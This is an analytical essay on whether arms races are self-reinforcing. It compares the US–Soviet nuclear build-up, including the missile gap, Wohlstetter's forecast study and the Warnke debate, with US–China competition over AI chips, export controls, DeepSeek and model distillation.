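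The line is clear in principle but hard to see from outside. A company can hand over its research to AI gradually, and a foreign spy who sees a busy data centre may not know how much of the work people still do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a country might miss the advance that lets its rival dominate, or might mistake ordinary activity for a threat and attack.

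The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* compares the plan with a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which countries that had signed a treaty to halt advanced AI would be willing to bomb a non-member's data centre. Stopping AI by force assumes that a rival can recognise a dangerous level of progress, and that an attack at that point would prevent anything worse. If AI went from helpful assistant to superintelligence in a few weeks, a government might not have time to notice, decide and act.

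MAIM also works only if each country's AI projects stay vulnerable. Its supporter in the comments suggested that governments might agree to keep their compute in a few large sites and be open about how they use it. That is the opposite of RAND's advice to spread data centres out and protect them. A government that followed the supporter's advice would expose its most valuable AI to its main rival, and would do so only if it trusted the rival to do the same.

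The threat of sabotage might therefore deter a single huge, conspicuous project to build superintelligence, but it is much less likely to slow steady progress at several companies. Wildeford and Delaney add that leaders would risk a war to stop superintelligence only if they were very confident that it was coming and would be decisive.

### Would faster progress make the rivals safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps's case for a fast and fairly open race rests on the hope that rivals who know where they stand will be less likely to misjudge each other. The models give some reason to doubt that clarity and speed would make them safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, seeing a rival's skill makes the leader safer only if the gap is large. If the two are nearly level, the leader responds by cutting its precautions. In the repeated game by Abraham and colleagues, restraint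 gets harder as human-level AI comes closer, so hurrying towards it would make a pause less likely.

But neither model includes a war started by such a misjudgement. If that kind of war is more likely than a loss of control, she could be right about speed even though the models are right about safety.

Openness can also show a government how capable its rival's AI is, which may frighten it into going faster. But it can show whether the rival has chosen to race or to pause, which both countries need to know in a trust dilemma. An agreement would ideally reveal each country's choice and hide its capability, but in practice the same test results could reveal both.

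## Did American and Soviet weapons programmes drive each other?

American restraint can slow China only if China responds to what the United States does. The US–Soviet nuclear race left a much longer record of how two rivals did or didn't respond to each other, and many of the documents are now public.

Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, gave the best-known statement of the idea that each side's weapons programme drove the other's. On 18 September 1967 he told newspaper editors that a nuclear build-up by one superpower, or even the realistic prospect of one, would trigger a reaction by the other, whatever either intended. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) quotes his conclusion: "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race."

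McNamara's planning rules help explain why he thought so. In the same speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) estimated that 400 American weapons could destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried over 2,200 weapons, yet he insisted that planners assume the "worst plausible case". If both governments plan like this, each builds weapons to counter a stronger rival than it actually faces, which gives the other more to fear.

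### The missile gap and two build-ups

In 1955 American intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, a fleet it never built. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the analysts began to worry about missiles. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, an estimate from that year put the Soviet force at 1,000 long-range missiles by mid-1961. In a comment printed with Wohlstetter's *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, the journalist Joseph Alsop, who invented the phrase "missile gap", recalled a much lower estimate of about 150 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Even 150 would have been alarming, because America's strategic forces then presented only about 50 targets.

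The higher forecasts assumed that Soviet factories could produce missiles as fast as American factories. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by exaggerating his programme. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960 and won the presidency. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs, fewer than the United States. McNamara recalled in an interview for WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency had produced different estimates, which he did not understand during the campaign.

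The American build-up went ahead anyway. Kennedy sped up the Polaris missile submarine programme ten days after taking office, and in March 1961 he announced a force of 29 submarines with 464 missiles. McNamara later raised this to 41 submarines with 656 missiles. Yet *Promise and Power* (Shapley, 2013) reports that McNamara heard in his first weeks in office about a Navy study that found some 200 such missiles would be enough. By 1967 the United States also had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and about 600 long-range bombers.

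The false alarm explains only part of this. In December 1962, well after the missile gap had turned out to be imaginary, McNamara privately advised Kennedy to take any reasonable estimate of what the country needed, "double it and buy it". He wanted a margin of safety against missiles the Soviet Union might build later. This fits his theory of worst-case planning, but not the simpler idea that each side matches the number of weapons the other builds.

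The Soviet build-up came next. The table gives rounded figures for ICBM launchers and total nuclear warheads, including those for short-range and defensive weapons. The American warhead totals are official, and the Soviet ones are estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

| Year | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 5 |
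| 1955 | 0 | 0 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1960 | Under 20 | Under 10 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1965 | 850 | 220 | 31,100 | 6,100 |
| 1970 | 1,050 | 1,300 | 26,000 | 11,600 |
| 1975 | 1,050 | 1,500 | 27,500 | 19,100 |
| 1980 | 1,050 | 1,400 | 24,100 | 30,100 |
| 1985 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 23,400 | 39,200 |

Soviet ICBM numbers rose fastest between October 1966 and October 1967, from 340 to 720. This may have been a reaction to how far behind the Soviet Union had been during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. New missiles take several years to design and build, so a response would have appeared around the mid-1960s.

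But the Soviet surge continued after the United States had stopped adding ICBMs. If Soviet leaders had wanted only to match the American total, they would have stopped at about 1,050. They may have been looking at other measures, since the United States still had more warheads and bombers. When each country can find a measure on which it is behind, a race can continue even after their forces are roughly equal.

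### Missile defence and multiple warheads

The clearest Cold War case of one side reacting to the other involved missile defences. McNamara argued that if the United States tried to protect its cities, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel the benefit. Time's *The Missing Card* describes the calculation that a heavy defence might cut American deaths in a nuclear war to 30 million, but a larger Soviet attack would raise them back to 120 million. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that a defence would make Soviet leaders less sure that a first strike could work.

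McNamara had made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

The United States was already reacting to Soviet defences, or to its forecasts of them. Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, recalled that at one point in the early 1960s American analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones designed to stop missiles.

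To get through the defences it expected the Soviet Union to build, the United States put several warheads, each with its own target, on the Minuteman III missile and on Poseidon, the successor to Polaris. Nitze thought these missiles helped persuade the Soviet Union not to build the defences, because an interceptor that could hit one warhead would be little use against many.

A 1972 treaty limiting missile defences removed much of the original reason for multiple warheads. The United States kept them, partly because they let one missile hit several targets, and by 1974 the Soviet Union was testing its own.

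Multiple warheads also gave both countries a new reason to worry, because they made striking first look more advantageous without either country adding a launcher. Suppose it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each must use two missiles to destroy one, and ends up worse off. If each missile carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five.

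### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from the missile gap. He reasoned that if American overestimates drove the race, they should show up in the government's forecasts. For *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he searched the Secretary of Defense's annual statements from 1962 to 1972 for long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, and found 51 that he could check against what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972.

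Each forecast gave a range. Wohlstetter counted how often the bottom, middle and top of the range were higher than the number the Soviet Union actually deployed:

| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 51 |
| Bottom of range too high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle of range too high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
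| Top of range too high | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Middle of range as a share of actual number, on average | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% | |

The errors were larger than they appear in the last row. Many of the missiles in each forecast already existed or were under construction when the Secretary made it, so he was predicting only the additions. The Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBMs as the midpoint of the forecast range, and about twice as many submarine missiles.

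The forecasts did not improve as evidence came in. In February 1962 the Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to have between 350 and 650 ICBMs by mid-1967, and the actual figure, about 570, was within that range. Later forecasts were usually too low. Wohlstetter attributed the underestimates to a belief that the Soviet Union needed only enough missiles to destroy some American cities. In 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as America's. As the number of Soviet missiles rose, officials and commentators took every pause in construction as a sign that the programme was ending.

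Even the intelligence errors behind the missile gap were less one-sided than people remembered. American analysts overestimated Soviet ICBMs but underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, and by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out.

Wohlstetter's test is strong evidence against the idea that the United States always exaggerated Soviet numbers. But the score of 49 out of 51 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the forecasts overlap. If officials wrongly believed in 1965 that Soviet construction would soon slow down, that one mistake would make their forecasts too low for several later years and several weapons. The test also begins in 1962, so it leaves out the two most famous overestimates, which came just before.

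Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone raised a more damaging objection in a reply printed with Wohlstetter's second article. Wohlstetter had counted missiles and bombers, they argued, but in the same period the United States had overestimated how quickly Soviet missiles would become accurate and carry several warheads, how far Soviet missile defences would spread, and how quickly China would acquire ICBMs. Officials used these forecasts to justify America's own multiple warheads and missile defences. Halperin and Stone suggested a more complicated pattern, in which Americans were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could make a new weapon, then too quick to assume it could mass-produce it, and then surprised at how long production lasted.

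They also pointed out that officials could win support for a large programme by making public only the frightening parts of a modest secret estimate.

### Can an overestimate slow a race?

Wohlstetter's second argument, which did not depend on the forecasts, was that even a government that exaggerates a threat may decide that a response would cost too much or achieve too little. McNamara refused to build a heavy missile defence because he thought the Soviet force could overwhelm it, so the larger he believed that force to be, the less reason he had to build the defence.

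Underestimating a rival can also increase military spending. In the early 1950s the United States began an enormous air-defence programme against Soviet bombers. The studies behind it assumed that Soviet ICBMs would not matter before the late 1960s. A more accurate forecast would have made much of that spending look futile.

These examples show that American and Soviet weapons programmes did not always follow a pattern of action and reaction. Overestimates could still do harm, depending on the weapon. An exaggerated forecast of Soviet missiles discouraged the United States from building a defence against them, while an exaggerated forecast of Soviet defences encouraged it to multiply its warheads.

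Wohlstetter then asked whether the United States had been racing at all. In 1974 dollars, its budget for strategic forces exceeded $19 billion in the peak years between 1956 and 1961. From 1961 it fell by an average of about 8% a year, to $6.77 billion in 1974. Soviet strategic spending rose steadily over roughly the same period, roughly in line with the Soviet economy. Wohlstetter concluded that the two countries were rivals but were not in an arms race.

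The total explosive power of the American strategic stockpile also fell, from a peak of two and a half times its 1972 level. That measure exaggerates the importance of large bombs, which waste much of their energy close to the target, so Wohlstetter also raised each weapon's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds. An eight-megaton bomb then counts as much as four one-megaton bombs, rather than eight. By this measure, American destructive power roughly halved between 1960 and 1972.

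Much of the decline came from retiring old weapons. The United States had nearly 1,500 medium bombers of one type in 1956 and later scrapped them all. It also cut its air-defence aircraft and missile launchers from over 8,000 in 1959 to less than a seventh of that in 1972. Wohlstetter thought commentators noticed each new system but overlooked the retirements.

A smaller budget can still buy a more threatening force. Between about 1960 and 1972, the number of American offensive strategic warheads rose by roughly half, while their average yield fell by more than three-quarters. Wohlstetter thought simple warhead counts were badly misleading, and he was right when it came to damage to cities. But many small, accurate warheads can destroy more missile silos than a few large, inaccurate ones. His budget figures rule out a runaway race in American spending up to 1974, but not a race in accuracy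 and in warheads per missile.

### Apes on a treadmill

Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied in 1975 with an article called "Apes on a Treadmill". *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019), by his grandson Paul S. Warnke, explains that the elder Warnke did not try to refute Wohlstetter's figures. In his view, the two countries were "jogging in tandem on a treadmill to nowhere". He thought the search for an advantage was senseless because neither country could turn a lead in nuclear weapons into military or political gains.

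Warnke cited missile defences and multiple warheads as his example of the two countries copying each other. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programmes and see whether the Soviet Union froze its build-up in response. If it did, the United States would take further steps.

Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's Secretary of Defense, gave the usual reply in 1979: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The falling budgets in Wohlstetter's figures support him. But the United States was adding warheads to its missiles while it cut spending, so a Soviet planner who looked at the missiles rather than the budget would not have seen restraint. The budget figures are therefore a poor test of Warnke's proposal.

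The argument resumed in Arms Control Today's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019). Gregory Jones, who had prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, complained that the elder Warnke had refused to believe them. Warnke had written that Wohlstetter could not mean that the United States was cutting back while the Soviet Union pressed on, and Jones replied that Wohlstetter meant exactly that. Jones also denied that Wohlstetter wanted to wreck arms control, and Wohlstetter had written that he favoured cutting both forces to equal, lower totals. The younger Warnke answered that Wohlstetter had picked measures that suited his case, and that the United States was well ahead in the number of missile warheads in the early 1970s.

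Both sets of numbers are correct. Jones's argument fits the evidence better on spending and the total stockpile, and the younger Warnke's fits better on the weapons that most worried military planners in the 1970s.

### Reasons at home

A country can also build weapons because people at home want them. Les Aspin, a member of Congress who often criticised the Pentagon, said in 1974 that the Pentagon's real competition was between the Army and the Navy and between offence and defence, never with the Soviet Union.

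The services tended to favour theories that suited their own weapons. A Navy study group argued in 1957 that the United States needed at most 1,000 megatons to target Soviet cities, but at least 10,000 to target Soviet forces. Early submarine missiles were too inaccurate to hit much except cities, so the Navy could carry out only the cheaper strategy. Wohlstetter accepted that rivalries between the services mattered, but pointed out that they need not raise total spending, because other departments compete for the same money and some officials' job is to cut spending.

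Electoral politics affected McNamara's 1967 speech. According to Canada Declassified's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, he explained why missile defences would provoke the Soviet Union, then announced that the United States would build a small one against China. China had no ICBMs at the time. Political pressure had been growing for some time. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) lists missile defence among five major issues on which McNamara and the Joint Chiefs could not agree. The Office of the Historian describes him telling President Lyndon Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for opposing a full system.

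The Soviet Union had similar struggles. Until 1960 its long-range missiles belonged to the Ground Forces, which had little interest in attacking another continent. Then a separate missile service, the Strategic Rocket Forces, became a powerful advocate for ICBMs. This is another possible explanation for the surge a few years later, since the new service would have wanted more missiles whatever Kennedy had done.

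Competing design bureaux, the state organisations that developed Soviet weapons, added to the demand. In the late 1960s two leading missile designers, Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel, competed to build the next light ICBM. The government eventually developed and deployed both designs. An American analyst counting new missile types could easily have taken the additional one as a sign of greater hostility towards the United States.

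### What former officials and Soviet records add

In *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) used documents and interviews with more than a dozen former senior officials from both parties to review major changes in American nuclear policy from the late 1960s onwards. They accept that the superpowers influenced each other, but reject the claims that the United States led the race and that the Soviet Union would have copied American restraint. They found no evidence for the second claim.

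Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, favours modernising American nuclear forces, and they present the history as a defence of current modernisation plans. That does not make them wrong, but the American officials they interviewed can explain their own decisions to approve weapons much better than they can explain Soviet leaders' decisions. Many of these officials had also spent their careers defending the programmes in dispute. The history starts in the late 1960s, so it leaves out the missile gap and the build-up that followed.

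One of their examples fits the theory better than they suggest. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under President Ronald Reagan, told them that McNamara's decision to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missiles let the Soviet Union design a force to destroy a fixed number of targets. If so, the Soviet Union was paying close attention to American choices and reacting to them. But it reacted to a limit by trying to exploit it, which is bad news for anyone hoping that restraint will spread.

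The best evidence from the Soviet side is a 1995 study for the Pentagon, for which John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials. According to Trachtenberg and colleagues, the study found that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons it built came mainly from a huge defence industry that needed steady production. General Andrian Danilevich, a war planner interviewed for the study, said that the Kremlin "strove to achieve superiority" and called this a natural result of world politics. Memories after a defeat can be unreliable, and a general may see the reasons for a programme differently from a factory director.

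Written records support part of the Halperin and Stone objection. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a former official in the Soviet Communist Party's defence-industry department. He found that the Soviet missiles of the 1970s were less accurate than American intelligence believed, and could not have destroyed most of the Minuteman force in a surprise attack. American governments had therefore overestimated what Soviet missiles could do, although they had underestimated how many the Soviet Union would build.

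The Soviet Union reacted most consistently to American bombers. From 1945 to the early 1960s it spent more on air defences than on strategic offensive forces. Those defences influenced the American move from bombs dropped by aircraft to missiles, which were harder to stop, and Wohlstetter thought they were the main reason for it. American strategic spending was falling for much of this long chain of action and reaction.

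### Do arms races lead to war?

An arms race could be wasteful without being dangerous, or could lead to war without accelerating. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Race* summarises the traditional worry that rivals become more fearful and hostile as their arsenals grow, until they fight.

Michael Wallace's 1979 study, the source of the spending test that Scharre applies to AI, was the first large statistical test of this idea. Wallace took 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 and asked whether each pair of countries had been in an arms race beforehand:

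| | Disputes | Led to war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an arms race | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Without an arms race | 71 | 3 | 4% |

Critics soon found problems. Erich Weede pointed out that many of the wars were parts of the two world wars, so counting each pair of enemies separately made one event look like many. Wallace also measured a race by multiplying the two countries' rates of growth in military spending, which meant that preparation by one side could count as a race. If one country's spending grew 30% a year and its rival's grew an ordinary 4%, the pair would score 120, more than the 100 for two countries whose spending both grew 10%.

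Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983. He combined disputes that belonged to the same war and counted a mutual build-up only if both countries had raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years. The effect nearly disappeared. Of 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up, 3 led to war (25%), compared with 10 of the other 74 (14%). With so few cases, one war more or less would change the comparison substantially.

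Susan Sample returned to the question in 1997 and in later work, using different measures and periods. She found that disputes between major powers before 1945 were more likely to become wars during a mutual build-up, but that there was no such effect once the powers had nuclear weapons.

All of these studies began with disputes, so they could not show whether arms races make disputes more or less common. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) instead studied pairs of long-standing rivals and found that those in an arms race were more likely both to have a military dispute and to go to war. But governments also arm because they expect to fight, so the same quarrel may cause both the race and the war. Limiting the study to rivals only partly solves this problem.

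The US–Soviet record fits Wallace's higher estimate poorly. By Jennings's dating, the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis both fell within an arms race. If each had carried Wallace's 82% risk of war, the chance of both ending without war would have been about 3%. At Diehl's 25%, it would have been 56%. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious explanation for the poor fit, so Wallace's estimate could be roughly right for 1914 but too high for 1962.

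### How much of the record fits a self-reinforcing race?

In Richardson's equations, a race levels off if one country stops responding, however strongly the other reacts.

That is close to what happened with launchers. The Soviet Union probably did react to the American lead of the early 1960s, although its new missile service and its factories also had their own reasons to build. The United States then saw the Soviet ICBM force grow from about 220 to 1,500 in a decade, but added almost no ICBMs of its own after 1967. The total stockpiles fit a pattern of mutual reaction even less well, since the American stockpile fell by a quarter between 1965 and 1985 while the Soviet one grew more than sixfold.

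Before 1965, the United States built up its arsenal in reaction to the Korean War, to forecasts and to Soviet conduct in general, rather than to match existing Soviet warheads. This period looks more like a runaway race, since American warheads increased by about 50% a year during the 1950s. But in 1960 the United States had 18,600 warheads and the Soviet Union had only 1,600. American growth then slowed just as the Soviet arsenal became large, even though a strong reaction to that arsenal should have accelerated it.

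Putting multiple warheads on each missile came closest to a self-reinforcing race. American planners overestimated Soviet defences and multiplied their warheads, and the Soviet Union followed. Each country's land-based missiles then became a greater danger to the other's. In the 1970s the number of warheads on long-range missiles rose several-fold on both sides, even though launcher numbers had nearly stopped growing. The race was limited because both countries had second-strike forces, nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. These included submarines, which the other side could not locate however many warheads it added. As long as those submarines were safe, neither country had to match every new warhead.

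## Do American and Chinese AI moves drive each other?

Historians can check theories about the nuclear race against Soviet documents. For AI, outsiders have only dated events and the reasons that governments and companies chose to give in public. The dates show who moved first, and a government sometimes says whom it is responding to. It is much harder to tell whether that government would have done the same thing without its rival's move.

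### American controls and Chinese chips

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rules, describes the controls as having grown unevenly since then but in a clear direction. The controls aim to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for advanced models, whether military or civilian. They were plainly aimed at China, but they were not a response to a Chinese chatbot, as they began nearly two months before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT set off the current boom.

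The 2022 American export controls can't have started China's drive to make its own chips, because the Chinese government had already created a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014. A second fund, of about 204 billion yuan, followed in 2019, the year the United States put Huawei on an export blacklist, and a third, of 344 billion yuan, in 2024. American pressure may explain why the later funds were larger, though China's need for chips was growing anyway.

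The threat of losing access to American chips led Chinese companies to stockpile them, and then led Beijing to try to end the country's dependence on them. For years Beijing had subsidised its own chip industry while Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's better products. In 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company, amid concern that Washington might cut off the supply. According to *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips*, regulators asked companies in August to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips, and later barred ByteDance from installing them in new data centres.

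In Richardson's terms, the export controls give China more reason to build chips while also making each chip harder to build. Huawei plans to put more compute into each chip, link more chips together and improve its software, and in September 2026 it brought parts of this plan forward. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030 because the controls restrict its most important ways of growing.

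### Selling chips to the rival

American policy has not simply become tighter, and Chinese policy has not simply followed it:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences for advanced AI chips | |
| April 2025 | Halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | |
| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | |
| August 2025 | | Asks companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips |
| December 2025 | Announces sales of the more powerful H200 | |
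| January 2026 | Starts to consider H200 licences case by case | Approves purchases of over 400,000 H200s |
| August 2026 | | Lets in small batches of H200s |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of chips in other countries | Threatens countermeasures |

Nvidia responded fastest to the early controls. It designed the H800 chip to stay within the 2022 limits, and when the United States restricted that chip too in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales, then reversed itself three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets, so it looks more like part of a bargain than a move in an arms race.

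The H200 decision went further. Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the chip if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, set out the conditions in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number that American customers receive, requires an independent laboratory to test each shipment, and bars exports that would delay American orders. With these conditions, BIS is trying to allow sales to China while keeping the United States ahead.

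Chinese regulators asked companies to stop ordering Nvidia chips about a month after H20 sales resumed. If each government had been reacting to the other's latest policy, China should have become more willing to buy when the United States became more willing to sell. The H200 had a similar reception. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) reports the January approvals. But AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far. By August, Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mostly for Chinese customers. Goel (2026), in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, attributes the delay to Beijing's restrictions.

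Beijing then let in small batches of H200 chips to help its leading AI companies compete with American ones. Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* reports that the two companies could buy up to 100,000 chips each but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. American rules did the opposite, since BIS would consider H200 licences for users inside China but would normally refuse them for sales to Chinese companies elsewhere.

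Beijing wants its companies to depend on Chinese chips, which conflicts with its aim of leading in AI. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports signs that Chinese chipmakers can't keep pace with the computing needs that come with that aim. The shortage affects the largest developers most. Smaller companies are easier to persuade to use domestic chips because they need less compute.

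China probably learned from the US export controls not to rely on American supply. It had supported its own chipmakers since 2014 without telling companies to stop buying from Nvidia, though it might eventually have shut Nvidia out anyway as part of an ordinary industrial policy. The lesson would act like one of Richardson's grievances, which remain even when the other side reduces its arms. American concessions may therefore slow China's chip programme much less than American restrictions sped it up.

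Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). On this view, the United States has more reason to sell chips to China as Huawei's chips improve. In an arms race, by contrast, a rival's progress makes a country less willing to help it. Nvidia would profit from the sales, and Beijing has weakened Huang's argument by protecting Huawei's market itself. But the American government has acted as if it agreed with him. Kessler pressed his Commerce Department staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter.

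### Rented chips and the rules as they stand

Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the compute they rent abroad at the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know will provide Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so providers would need more than 1,300 separate sites to supply the equivalent of a million H100s without a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to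 get a licence.

The clearest chain of action and reaction in the record concerns chips. The United States restricted them, Chinese companies rented them instead, and the United States then restricted renting. BIS (2026) doesn't name China in its official statement, but it says the rule should stop the use of remote computing to circumvent existing restrictions.

Domestic politics decided when the last step came. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays an Axios report that the Commerce Department had delayed the rule for a year, although Trump had approved action three times. Lutnick feared a trade conflict with China, while the Treasury wanted the rule. The rule appeared days after Huang had resigned over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of funnelling Nvidia chips into China.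 Nvidia has since reinstated him. Trump said of the split in his cabinet that one man wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blow up".

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within a day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

As of December 2026, exporters can therefore apply to sell the H200 and weaker chips to users in China, and BIS decides case by case. BIS presumes it will deny applications to sell anything more powerful. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. American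 companies are exempt from this requirement. But the rule formally cancelled most of a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration, including export controls on AI model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

Smuggling weakens all of this by an unknown amount. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang conceded, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Huang says in his defence that Nvidia did not know.

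### DeepSeek's release and the American response

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and Trump soon called it a wake-up call for American industry. In this case, an American leader cited a Chinese advance as a reason to compete harder.

The Trump administration's policy doesn't show a matching change. Trump cancelled Biden's order on safety reporting on his first day in office, the same day R1 came out, so he was not responding to R1. The Biden administration had issued its worldwide licensing system before R1. In the six months after R1's release, Trump's officials stopped H20 sales in April, announced that they would not enforce the Biden system, and then allowed H20 sales again. The halt might have been a response to DeepSeek, but the other two decisions made it easier for other countries to get American chips.

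R1 probably mainly strengthened arguments that people were already making. Amodei cited DeepSeek when he called for stricter chip controls, but he had wanted democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI since at least 2024. He called this an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, according to Mateusz's analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis.

Companies reacted more directly. Arbel and Tokson cite reports that Meta set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it. DeepSeek had itself built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to use. Arbel and Tokson also argue that a shortage of compute forces Chinese laboratories to use it more efficiently. If so, American chip controls pushed DeepSeek towards methods that American companies then wanted to copy.

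### Distillation

DeepSeek's V3 model, the predecessor of R1, repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced jokes from OpenAI's GPT-4. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, because ChatGPT's answers are all over the internet and can end up in ordinary training data.

Anthropic's evidence is more specific. Arbel and Tokson report that the company found distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which together had more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping its Chinese rivals out, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copied answers improved the three companies' models.

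The American companies had tried to prevent this. OpenAI blocked access from mainland China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. Fraudulent accounts are an obvious way around such bans. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the laboratories and the government acted against distillation, rented chips and smuggled chips all at once in November 2026.

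These measures are meant to reduce the leak that lets followers catch up; they don't directly improve American models. In the earlier example, a follower that closed 10% of the gap each month settled five months behind. If better security halved the leak to 5%, the follower would settle ten months behind. The United States would have a longer lead, but the lead wouldn't keep growing.

### How far behind is China?

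Parekh, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, says the best Chinese models are now nine months behind the best American ones, up from between three and six months. Such figures depend on which tests people use, and they usually cover only released models. If the lag has grown, the November rule is unlikely to be the cause, because training a model takes months and the rule had been in force for ten days when Parekh wrote.

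China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest American models are closed, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is partly China's lag behind the United States.

The gap in compute is much wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, another Epoch AI study, Cottier and Bye (2026) compare Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Using satellite images and public documents, they estimate that Horinger could supply up to 286 megawatts of power to AI computers and has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

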